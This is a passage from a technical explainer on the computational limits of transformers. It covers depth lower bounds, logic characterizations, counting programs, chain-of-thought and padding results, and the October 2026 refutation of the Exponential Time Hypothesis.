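The order of the input makes this hard. The position with Ann's employer comes after the list of firms, so it can look up who ran the firm, but it can't receive the year because the year comes later. Its vector is too small to store an answer for every year. The last position has the year, but it needs one layer to get the name, a second to get the firm and a third to get the person who ran it. Three layers are therefore enough, and the theorem implies that two are not. In general, L + 1 layers can do the task with a size that grows only as a power of log n.

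An L-layer transformer with a causal mask cannot do the task if Hdp ≤ n^(1/16ᴸ). The table applies this bound to layers the size of GPT-3's, where Hdp = 96 × 128 × 16 = 196,608.

| Layers and lookups | Hdp must be larger than | Text length at which GPT-3-sized layers must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/16) | about 10⁸⁵ tokens |
| 2 | n^(1/256) | about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens |
| 3 | n^(1/4096) | about 10²¹⁶⁸³ tokens |

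The theorem therefore shows only that no fixed width, with precision growing like log n, is enough at every length. It sets no limit at any length a computer could process. Chen and colleagues allow any function after each attention step, so the result covers layer normalization, position encodings and mixture-of-experts layers. If an embedding is the last token's vector from such a model, no downstream head, linear or not, can recover the answer from it at every length.

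The proof goes through the network layer by layer, keeping a large set of possible contents for the early tables that all give the later positions the same bits. At each layer, it selects messages that are compatible with many of the remaining contents and discards the contents that don't match them. Many possible contents remain after L layers, because one layer carries at most 2Hdp bits from an earlier table to each later token and each table is much longer than everything after it. These include two versions of z_L that differ in an entry the query can reach. The last position ends up with the same vector for both, so the network's answer is wrong for one of them.

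The causal mask is essential because it prevents positions in the tables from receiving the query w. The information passed from one table to a later one therefore depends only on those tables and the text before them. Without the mask, positions in the largest table could receive w in the first layer and then compute exactly what the last position needs.

Encoders have no such mask and can do the task in far fewer layers. The first layer copies w to every position, which determines the entry in the next table that each entry leads to. The second layer combines pairs of these links, so each entry is linked to one two tables ahead. Each later layer doubles the distance, to four tables, then eight, so the number of layers grows like log L.

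A different task might still be out of reach for encoders, but proving it would be hard. Chen and colleagues show that a proof that encoders need a width of n^ε for some task would imply a major lower bound for threshold circuits. Existing lower bounds for threshold circuits are too weak to prove limits on encoders, because a threshold circuit needs at least on the order of n² wires to imitate even one attention layer.

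In February 2026, Chakrabarti and colleagues described the theorem as still the only unconditional lower bound for more than one layer, and added that its proof fails if the network contains any encoder layers. Dooley and colleagues' VC-dimension bound covers encoders, but it doesn't give an example of a function on ordinary text that encoders can't express.

Running time gives an explicit but artificial limit for encoders. A transformer of fixed depth and width compares all pairs of positions, so it takes about n² steps. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that no algorithm that fast can always decide whether a given program halts within n¹⁰ steps. No such transformer can either, as long as its position encodings are easy to compute. This limit has nothing to do with depth. No one has yet proved unconditionally that encoders with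 logarithmic precision fail at something a simple program does quickly, such as following five cups.

### Can a faster model replace attention?

The n² steps take a long time on long texts, so engineers have designed models that need fewer, such as Mamba and various forms of linear attention. In 2024 Josh Alman and Hantao Yu argued that no such model can do everything a transformer can. They represent each document as a vector based on the words it contains and measure the similarity of two documents by the angle between their vectors. By their argument, a transformer can find the most similar pair among n documents, but no model that runs in time n^(2−ε), for a fixed ε > 0, can do so on every input.

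The argument rests on the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether a set of n vectors of zeros and ones contains two that never have a one in the same place. For documents, this means deciding whether two of them have no word in common, or equivalently, whether the least similar pair has similarity zero. The proof for the most similar pair needs a longer translation from this problem.

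A transformer can solve this problem directly if each document is one token. The attention score of two documents is −4 ln n times the number of words they share, and a blank token has the score −2 ln n. If some other document shares no words with the current one, its score is 0 and it gets nearly all the weight. Otherwise, the blank token gets nearly all the weight. Another layer then checks whether any two documents have no words in common.

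Under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no algorithm does much better than comparing all pairs. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem for vectors of length c log n in time n^(2−ε). According to Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, the best known algorithm takes n^(2 − 1/O(log c)) steps. This is faster than comparing all pairs for any fixed c, but the saving in the exponent shrinks towards zero as c grows, which is consistent with the conjecture.

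### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, the main reason to believe the orthogonal vectors conjecture was a stronger hypothesis about logical formulas. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x or y or not z". Trying every choice for N variables takes about 2ᴺ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618ᴺ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cN) steps. Its strong form held that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm takes only 2^((1−ε)N) steps when clauses have up to k variables.

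Both are false. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that, for every fixed k, solves the problem in time

(N + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(N log log N / √(log N)))

where m is the number of clauses. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant times N. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), posted the next day, refuted the hypothesis as well, with a proof that an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies produced versions for the proof checker Lean, and Computational Complexity points to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali.

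The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Theorems that assume ETH still lose their premise, because ETH concerns how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large.

The effect on the document argument depends on the direction of a reduction called split and list, which Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, describes in detail. Take a formula with N variables and divide them into two halves. Each half has about 2^(N/2) possible assignments. For each of these, write a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Zhou's example is

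(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

Setting x₁ to false and x₂ to true satisfies the last two clauses, which gives the vector (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ to true and y₂ to false satisfies only the first clause, which gives (0, 1, 1). No clause has a 1 in both vectors, so together the two halves satisfy the formula.

An algorithm that solves orthogonal vectors in time n^1.9 would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps, because n is about 2^(N/2). The strong hypothesis ruled this out for large enough k, so it implied the orthogonal vectors conjecture. But the reduction does not work in reverse, so the new algorithm for formulas gives no faster way to compare vectors.

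Alman and Yu's argument no longer proves anything if it assumes the strong hypothesis, which is false, but it is as valid as before if it starts from the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The version based on that conjecture also covers finding approximately the most similar pair of documents from two separate lists, because Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams proved in 2019 that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors exists if and only if one exists for finding the pair with the largest inner product, even to within a constant factor.

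| Assumption | Status in early December 2026 | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | false | nothing |
| Orthogonal vectors conjecture | open | no model that runs in time n^(2−ε) finds the most similar pair on every input |
| Zhou's replacement hypothesis | open | orthogonal vectors is hard for longer vectors, whose length is a power of log n |
| None | proved by Chukhin | constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need at least n^(2−ε) gates for orthogonal vectors of such length |

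Zhou replaces the strong hypothesis with one about a special family of formulas whose clauses get longer as N grows. OpenAI's algorithm is only guaranteed to be fast for clauses of fixed length, so it doesn't refute the new hypothesis. But the new hypothesis gives Alman and Yu weaker support, because it doesn't cover vectors of length c log n and researchers have had only months to test it.

Chukhin's theorem relies on no unproved assumptions, but it doesn't cover circuits with majority gates. It therefore has little bearing on models with logarithmic precision, which can count.

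The evidence for the orthogonal vectors conjecture is now weaker. What remains is that decades of work have failed to produce a much faster algorithm, which was also true of 3SUM until October. Even if the conjecture is false, a faster algorithm could save very little time. For 3SUM, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 per cent on a million numbers, even if we ignore constant factors.

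For models like Mamba, the communication argument gives a limit that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Such a model reads from left to right and stores what it retains of the earlier text in a fixed-size state. With L layers and S bits of state in each, at most LS bits pass from the earlier documents to the last one. Suppose the vocabulary has 24 words, and each earlier document contains "the" and exactly eleven others. There are 1,352,078 such documents, and any two share at least "the". If the last document consists of the twelve words missing from one of them, it shares no word with that document but at least one with every other. To answer correctly in every case, the model must store exactly which of the 1,352,078 documents it has read, which takes about 1.35 million bits. As the vocabulary grows, the number of bits needed soon exceeds any fixed LS. Dooley and colleagues report that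 Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved limits for recurrent networks, linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba by bounding their VC dimension.

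## How much does each added layer buy?

Communication bounds rule out particular tasks at a given depth, but they don't describe everything a model of that depth can do. For some kinds of transformer, researchers have found an exact description of what the model can compute, usually in the form of a small logic or programming language. If nesting one more operation in that language takes one more layer, the description also shows what each layer adds.

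### Two logics about the past

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) identifies exactly which languages transformers with unique-hard attention can recognize. The transformers it studies have no position encodings and use a strict causal mask, so each position attends to earlier positions but not to itself.

A language is star-free if we can build it from single symbols using only "or", "not" and "followed by", without an operation that repeats something any number of times. The empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language, because they are exactly the strings of a's and b's that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The strings made up only of a's, with an even number of them, do not form a star-free language.

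Linear temporal logic describes the same class, and its key operation is "since". "P since Q" is true at a position if Q was true somewhere earlier and P has been true at every position in between. One hard-attention head can compute this by selecting the nearest earlier position where Q is true or P is false, then checking whether Q is true there.

Soft attention can do less than this if it rounds every attention weight to a constant number of bits. Li and Cotterell (2025) prove in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that such transformers, again with a strict mask and no position encodings, are as expressive as a logic whose only operator for order is "earlier". "Earlier Q" is true at a position if Q is true at some earlier position. A string satisfies a formula if the formula is true just after the end of the string, where the transformer has a special end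 token.

This logic can express that a string begins with b by saying that some earlier b has nothing before it. It can't express that a string ends with b, because a formula that nests "earlier" at most three deep gives the same answer for bababa and bababab, and the same happens with deeper nesting on longer alternating strings. The logic covers exactly the languages recognized by automata that never return to a state they have left. An automaton can check the first symbol with one change of state, but to keep track of the last symbol it has to switch back and forth between states.

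Unique-hard attention can find the last symbol because its tie-breaking rule selects the nearest position. Soft attention gives identical vectors the same weight, however far away they are. So soft attention is weaker than unique-hard attention at constant precision. At logarithmic precision, however, it can compute majority, which unique-hard attention cannot.

Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each of the five languages the logic can express, at least one run got every test string right. For the seven it can't express, the best runs scored between 52 per cent (parity) and 90 per cent, with 65 per cent for "ends with b". The pattern fits the theorem, but rounding can't be the cause, because the models used 32-bit numbers and no head lost its attention weights to rounding at these lengths.

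### A language for counting

A transformer can count at constant precision if it keeps the sums in the numerator and denominator of the softmax average exact and rounds only their ratio. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that such transformers, with a causal mask and no position encodings, can compute exactly what C-RASP programs can.

C-RASP is a small programming language. At every position in a string, a program can check the symbol there, count the positions up to and including that one where some condition is true, add and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". The program accepts the string if its final condition is true at the last position. The table shows a program for balanced brackets and its values on a string that isn't balanced.

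| Line of the program | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened = number of "(" so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| closed = number of ")" so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| error = opened < closed | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| errors = number of positions so far with an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| accept = (opened = closed) and (errors = 0) | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

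The string has three brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because a bracket closed too early at two positions.

The depth of a program is how deeply it nests counts inside other counts. This one has depth 2, because it counts errors and detecting each error requires comparing counts. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove that a language has a program of depth k if and only if a transformer with k layers recognizes it, provided every input begins with a start token.

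A layer compares two counts with a head like the one for majority. Here the head averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, so the average is negative if more brackets have closed than opened. The model in the theorem always rounds down, so even a tiny negative average stays below zero and the feed-forward network can detect it. Rounding to the nearest fixed-point number would turn a small negative average into zero, the same value as when the counts are equal.

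The width of the network depends on the number of lines in the program. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) states that a width of about twice the number of variables is enough, and that more compact encodings might need less.

C-RASP also includes the language ab, abab, ababab and so on, because a program can check that the number of a's so far always equals the number of b's or exceeds it by one. Li and Cotterell's logic excludes this language, and the best model they trained scored 88 per cent on it. A transformer with 32-bit precision should be able to count over 500 symbols, so the model's errors probably come from training.

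### One more block, one more layer

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang used C-RASP to prove that every added layer lets a transformer recognize new languages. Their examples use strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. A transformer with k layers can recognize the strings with exactly k blocks, but one with k − 1 layers cannot.

For three blocks, a program checks that the string contains an a, later a b, and later another a, and that it doesn't contain b, a, b in that order. To find the last a in the first pattern, it counts the a's that come after a b that comes after an a. This takes three nested counts, and each further block takes one more.

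The proof that fewer layers are not enough starts with programs of depth 1. These compare only the total numbers of a's and b's, so they can't detect order beyond checking the last symbol. To reduce a deeper program to depth 1, the proof represents each string as a path on a grid, with a step right for each a and a step up for each b. An innermost comparison of counts, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", then corresponds to a straight line dividing the grid.

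A program has only finitely many such lines, so a large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of them crosses. While the path is inside this rectangle, the results of the innermost comparisons don't change. We can fix the parts of the string before and after the rectangle and replace those comparisons with their results, which makes the program one level shallower. Repeating this leaves a program of depth 1, and the proof chooses the rectangles so that part of the string can still vary.

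Suppose a program of depth 2 could recognize strings with three blocks. After one reduction, the string starts with a fixed block of a's and a fixed block of b's, and ends with fixed a's. If the free part in the middle consists of b's followed by a's, the whole string has three blocks. If the middle has the same number of each letter but the a's come first, the string has five. The remaining program can't distinguish the two strings, because they have the same counts and the same last symbol.

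Chen and colleagues also use a chain of lookups to separate each depth from the next, but their bound limits width and allows the weights to change with input length. Here the width can be any constant, and the same weights must work at every length. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove a similar hierarchy, with different languages, for three common kinds of position encoding. Yang, Chiang and Angluin had already shown that each added layer increases expressive power under unique-hard attention.

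To test the prediction, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang trained transformers with one to ten layers to predict which symbols could come next in strings with a given number of blocks. This task is easier than recognition because the network never has to reject an invalid string, and according to the theory, k blocks need only k − 2 layers. Training strings had 201 to 250 symbols, and test strings had up to 400. A string counted as correct only if the prediction was right at every position.

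| Blocks | Layers the theory requires | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with the required layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 9 | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 11 | 9 | 31% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

Accuracy jumps at the predicted depth in every row, though with 12 blocks the networks still failed on many strings. Networks with one layer too few got up to 77 per cent of the strings right, which is consistent with a theorem that implies only that they must fail on some string. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang left out position encodings because they expected that including them would make the limits appear only on extremely long inputs. The close match is therefore weak evidence about ordinary language models, which usually have position encodings.

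### Sixteen shuffles in four rounds

Counting blocks takes one more layer for each block, but many problems that look just as sequential need far fewer layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers whose number of layers grows with log n can recognize every regular language, which includes tracking five cups through n shuffles.

The network combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as an NC1 circuit for this problem does. With 16 shuffles, position 2 first combines shuffles 1 and 2, position 4 combines shuffles 3 and 4, and so on. The odd positions then drop out. In the second round, position 4 combines its result with position 2's, position 8 combines its result with position 6's, and so on, after which positions 2, 6, 10 and 14 drop out. Later rounds pair the remaining positions in the same way until position 16 holds the combination of all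 16 shuffles.

| Round | Positions that compute a new result | Shuffles that position 16 has combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 | 15 and 16 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 3 | 8, 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 to 16 |

In round 3, for example, attention at position 16 fetches the result from position 12, which covers shuffles 9 to 12. The feed-forward network then looks up the combination in a table. Five cups have 120 arrangements, so the table needs 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The method also works with a causal mask, because each position needs only earlier results.

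A round takes more than one layer, since the network also has to find the right position and overwrite old results. If the weights may depend on the input length, the construction needs

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 21 layers for 16 shuffles and 45 for 1,024. If the network instead repeats the same block of layers in every round, each round takes eight layers, because the positions also have to work out whether they still take part.

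A transformer can also determine graph connectivity by doubling. It starts with single edges and doubles the length of path it can detect in each round. For example, a path of at most eight steps leads from one node to another if some node in the middle is within four steps of both. For a graph with n nodes, this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, n³ padding tokens (one for every combination of start, middle and end), and a mixture of heads with and without a causal mask.

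If fixed-depth transformers can't solve either problem, as most researchers expect, then logarithmic depth lets transformers solve problems that fixed depth can't. Increasing the depth further adds more power. Svete and colleagues show that, with enough padding and logarithmic precision, transformers whose depth grows like (log n)ᵈ can compute exactly what polynomial-size threshold circuits of the same depth can. But even these transformers can't apply a set of if-then rules, or check whether a given grammar generates a string, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm.

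### Layers, width and written steps

Adding width helps much less than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input length n, provided that a simple program can write out its weights. So if TC0 differs from NC1, the width would have to grow faster than any power of n for the transformer to follow the cups at every length. A fixed-depth transformer also stays in TC0 if it writes about log n intermediate tokens, whereas adding about log n layers is enough to follow the cups.

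They measured the cost of depth and width by training transformers on the 60 shuffles of five cups that cause the difficulty. Each model saw 100 million sequences, and they recorded the last position at which it was still at least 95 per cent accurate. They varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and the width from 128 to 1,024 at a depth of six. For each size they kept the best run. Straight lines fit the results well:

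layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 log₂(width) − 41.7

So doubling the length takes about five more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven shuffles. The table applies both formulas.

| Shuffles | Layers needed at width 512 | Width needed with six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 600 |
| 50 | 11 | 6,800 |
| 100 | 16 | 840,000 |
| 200 | 21 | 13 billion |

The widths for 50 or more shuffles are extrapolated from only four measured widths, so they show the trend but aren't reliable estimates of the width needed. The depth figures are within the range tested. The number of layers added each time the number of shuffles doubles is close to the four in the construction, but this alone doesn't show that the trained networks combined shuffles in pairs.

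### Layers as rounds of communication

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, explain the power of logarithmic depth by comparing transformers with a cluster of computers. In the cluster model, called massively parallel computation, each machine stores a small part of the input. In each round, a machine can do any amount of work on its own data and then exchange messages, but it can't send or receive more than fits in its memory.

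A transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate R rounds, and a number of rounds proportional to L can simulate L layers. The first simulation is useful only for machines with little memory, because if each machine stores n^δ words, the transformer needs width roughly n^(4δ). Once δ reaches 1/4, the width is roughly n, so a single position could store the whole input and depth would no longer matter.

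Existing algorithms for such clusters can therefore be converted into transformers. One of them finds the connected parts of a graph in a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the largest distance between two connected nodes. It needs a width that grows as a small power of n, but none of the n³ padding tokens. Researchers conjecture that a cluster needs on the order of log n rounds to distinguish one ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2. If so, transformers of limited width also need on the order of log n layers for this task.

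Sanford and colleagues also studied multi-hop lookup, which repeats the induction-head task. Each hop goes from a token to its most recent earlier occurrence and then one token forward. In the string

d b e a d c a

the last a leads to the second d, because that d follows the earlier a. A second hop leads to b, which follows the first d.

A transformer with a causal mask can make k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first two layers find where one hop leads from every position. In each later layer, every position looks up the destination stored at its own destination, which doubles the length of the jump. Sixteen hops take six layers and a thousand take eleven. Trained transformers showed the same depth threshold, and their learned solutions resembled this construction.

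This shortcut doesn't work for Chen and colleagues' chain of lookups under a causal mask, because the query comes after the tables. In multi-hop lookup, every jump depends only on earlier text. So the number of layers a chain of reasoning needs depends on the order of the text as well as the number of steps.

### A model with 80 layers

Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, has 80 layers, so the construction for five cups can run 18 rounds, enough for 2¹⁸ = 262,144 shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal give about 440,000 because they allow a fraction of a round. The TC0 bound therefore doesn't prevent an 80-layer model from following the cups through a text of several hundred pages, and its last-token embedding could include their final arrangement.

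With 24 layers, the depth of the larger version of BERT, the same construction handles only 16 shuffles, though it is always right. Trained 24-layer models can handle more if some errors are allowed. The fitted formula puts them at about 300 shuffles with 95 per cent accuracy. At 80 layers it gives about a million, but that is far beyond the depths and lengths in the experiment.

For graphs, the number of tokens becomes the limit long before the number of layers does. Eighty layers would be enough for 2.1 billion nodes, but the construction would then need about 10²⁸ padding tokens. A context of a million tokens has room for only 99 nodes, which need no more than 32 layers.

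These lengths apply to networks whose weights are used for a single task. A general language model also uses its layers for many other things, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will learn to combine shuffles in pairs.

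## Do intermediate steps, padding or loops remove the limits?

A transformer can also get more computation out of its existing layers by writing intermediate tokens before it answers, processing blank tokens alongside the input, or running the same layers several times. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, written tokens and repeated layers can take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0, but blank tokens alone can't.

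### Why writing a token adds a step

Within a single pass, information only moves up through the layers. A result computed in layer 12 at one position can't enter layer 1 at another, so a 12-layer network performs at most 12 layers of work in sequence. Writing a token removes this limit, because the model turns its last hidden state into a token that becomes the next input and passes through all 12 layers again. With T written tokens, the longest sequence of dependent operations is roughly T times as long.

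Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turn this idea into a proof by having the transformer evaluate a Boolean circuit one gate at a time and write each gate's output as a token. The position encoding contains the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs, attention fetches the input values, and the feed-forward network combines them. To compute "y and not x", for example, the model reads x and y, writes the value of "not x", and then writes the answer. The circuit can have any depth, because later steps can read every earlier gate's output as input. T written tokens are therefore enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, even at constant precision, if the width grows like log n.

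This construction stores the circuit in the position encodings, so it needs a different network for each input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses a single network for all lengths. Like Pérez and colleagues' network, it writes one token for each step of the Turing machine it simulates, but it uses logarithmic precision and no special position encodings.

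### How many steps buy how much

The power of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input length n. For transformers with logarithmic precision, the main results are:

| Number of written tokens | What a fixed-depth transformer can express |
|---|---|
| about log n | nothing outside TC0 |
| about n | every regular language, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| any power of n | exactly the problems in P |

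The first row follows from an argument by Li and colleagues, who prove it for fixed-point numbers. Suppose the model writes only zeros and ones. If it writes log₂ n tokens, there are n possible chains. For an input of length 1,024, that is 1,024 chains of ten tokens each. A circuit can try all the chains in parallel, check which one the transformer would have written, and output the answer at the end of that chain. This makes the circuit larger but adds only a constant to its depth. If the model writes n tokens, there are 2ⁿ chains, too many for a circuit of polynomial size to try. Merrill and Sabharwal report that they have not found any concrete reasoning problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help.

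The n² limit in the second row comes from the computation needed to run the transformer. Each new token attends to all earlier ones, so an ordinary program can simulate n written steps in n² operations, up to logarithmic factors. For the same reason, a transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve only problems in P. It can solve all of them, including the problems about if-then rules and grammars that a single pass probably can't solve.

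In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove, without any unproved assumption, that at every length from n upwards, sufficiently longer chains can solve more problems. For every ε > 0 and every reasonable bound r(n) ≥ n, chains of about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens solve some problem that chains of about r(n) tokens can't. For example, chains of about n^1.01 tokens are more powerful than chains of about n.

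The time hierarchy theorem implies that n⁹ written steps can solve problems that n steps cannot. For the proof, we assume that n^1.01 steps are no better than n. Adding blank symbols to the input makes a long chain short relative to the input, so the assumption also covers slightly longer chains. Repeating this extends the assumption to n⁹ steps, which contradicts the theorem. Because the proof works by contradiction, it doesn't identify a natural problem that needs the extra steps.

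### Five cups, one arrangement at a time

The model can follow five cups by writing down their arrangement after each shuffle. The example below uses the two shuffles from the AND-gate construction. Shuffle A moves the cups at places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, and shuffle B moves the cups at places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. Each token gives the places of cups 1 to 5 in order.

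| Shuffle | A | B | reverse of A | reverse of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written token | 23451 | 15243 | 54132 | 35214 |

The last arrangement isn't 12345, so the model writes one more token, "no". Each step needs only the previous arrangement and the next shuffle, and the feed-forward network can look up the result in a table. Parity works the same way, with two states instead of 120. For 10110, the model writes odd, odd, even, odd, odd.

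The harder part is to find the next shuffle. To write arrangement k, the model has to fetch shuffle k from the input. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a head with equal weights computes 1/k from the number of tokens written so far, and another computes 1/j at position j of the input. Layer normalization then turns each of these numbers x into a vector of length one:

φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

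The dot product of φ(1/k) and φ(1/j) is 1 if j = k and less than 1 otherwise, so hard attention selects the right shuffle. But at the thousandth shuffle, the right position scores only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ more than its neighbours, and 32-bit numbers close to 1 can't represent such a small difference. The number of bits needed still grows only like log n, as the theorem requires, but a trained model would have to find shuffle k in some other way.

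In experiments by Li and colleagues, small transformers learned to compose shuffles of five cups only if they wrote out the intermediate arrangements. Without them, accuracy was mostly around 20 per cent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. To test whether the intermediate arrangements helped only by supplying more training data, the researchers also trained models to predict them at the input positions, without reading them back. These models did worse than the ones that wrote the arrangements out, especially with few layers, which supports the explanation that the benefit comes from sequential computation.

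### How short can the chain be?

A chain as long as the input is slow and expensive, so a shorter one would be useful. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that for unique-hard attention, several common tasks have no substantially shorter chain. Up to constant factors, the bounds are:

| Task | Written tokens needed | Best chain they give |
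|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N, by writing the running parity |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | N | N log N, by a Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | N | N, by listing the lower half in order |
| Finding out whether a path connects two nodes, with E edges and V nodes | E log V | E log V, by breadth-first search |

The usual school method for multiplication would take about N² written tokens.

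The proof extends Hahn's argument, in which fixing a small share of the input bits makes each hidden state depend on at most c of the others. In a network with L layers of H heads, fixing at most cHL more bits then determines one written token, and fixing at most cHLT determines a whole chain of T tokens, including the answer. If T grows more slowly than the input, most of the bits are still free. Flipping one of them would change the parity but not the answer, so T must grow in proportion to the input.

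To establish that parity needs this many steps, the proof has to rule out shortcuts. It isn't enough that every bit matters and a hard-attention head selects only one position. Every bit can also matter when the task is to check whether all bits are ones, yet a single head can do that without any written tokens by looking for a zero.

The theorem also implies that, under unique-hard attention, a regular language either needs no chain, because it is in AC0, or, like the five-cup problem, needs a chain at least proportional to the input's length.

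These bounds don't carry over directly to soft attention, since Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network computes parity without writing any intermediate tokens. Amiri and colleagues argue that such solutions are hard to learn, and leave open whether another kind of attention allows short chains that training can find. For the cup problem with logarithmic precision, a chain of n tokens is enough, and if TC0 ≠ NC1, the chain must grow faster than log n. That leaves a wide gap between the known bounds.

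Trained models could shorten the chain a little. On strings of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues found that transformers still computed parity when they wrote only every second or third running parity, but failed when they skipped more. This fits the theorem, which allows shortening by a constant factor.

### Blank tokens add room but no depth

Padding tokens are like a chain of thought in which every token is blank. The model doesn't have to generate them, so it can process them all at once, which takes much less time than generating tokens one by one. But each padding token passes through the layers only once, at the same time as the rest of the text. Adding polynomially many padding tokens makes the circuit that simulates the transformer larger but no deeper, so the transformer stays in TC0.

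The extra positions can still help with problems in TC0. Suppose the task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and we add one blank token for each pair of positions. At each blank token, the transformer can retrieve the two numbers, add them and look for a third that cancels the sum. A list of 1,000 numbers needs a million blank tokens.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) generalizes this to every problem in TC0. It uses an older theorem that any problem in (uniform) TC0 can be described by a logical formula with statements such as "for most pairs of positions i and j". For a formula with k variables and a text of n tokens, the construction adds nᵏ padding tokens, one for every way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula at all of these tokens in parallel. Transformers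 with average-hard attention and polynomial padding therefore compute exactly TC0. This much padding is rarely practical, though, since a formula with three variables needs a billion padding tokens for a text of 1,000 tokens.

A smaller amount of padding removes the restriction of a causal mask. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a masked transformer can imitate an unmasked one with L layers if Ln padding tokens follow a text of n tokens. The first n padding tokens compute the first layer, and each can draw on the whole text because it comes after it. The next n compute the second layer, and so on. Chen and colleagues' chain of lookups, which is hard for masked models because the query comes last, therefore needs far fewer layers with this padding.

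Padding doesn't replace written steps on problems that are hard for the model's type of attention. Amiri and colleagues prove that a transformer with unique-hard attention can't compute parity with any polynomial number of padding tokens, while written steps need only about n tokens for an input of length n. Their trained models also gained little on parity from padding with dots.

### Repeating the layers

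A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times, and the number of repetitions can depend on the length of the input. This adds sequential steps without adding weights. The construction that combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs works this way. Merrill and Sabharwal use a block of eight layers, repeated log₂ n times, followed by nine final layers. For 1,024 shuffles, this comes to 89 sequential layers, each processing the whole input in parallel, compared with more than 1,000 sequential passes for writing out the arrangements.

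With polynomial padding, a transformer that repeats its layers a power of log n times can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems with fast parallel algorithms, but not every problem in P unless NC = P. A transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve every problem in P, but it loses the parallel processing that makes loops fast.

The number of repetitions also affects how much precision matters. Without loops, constant precision keeps padded transformers in AC0. But Svete and colleagues prove that constant-precision transformers can compute everything that AND, OR and NOT gates can compute at logarithmic depth if the layers repeat about log n times. This includes all of NC1, and therefore parity, majority and the five cups. The width has to grow like log n, and the position encodings must supply information, such as remainders, that a constant-precision network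 can't compute.

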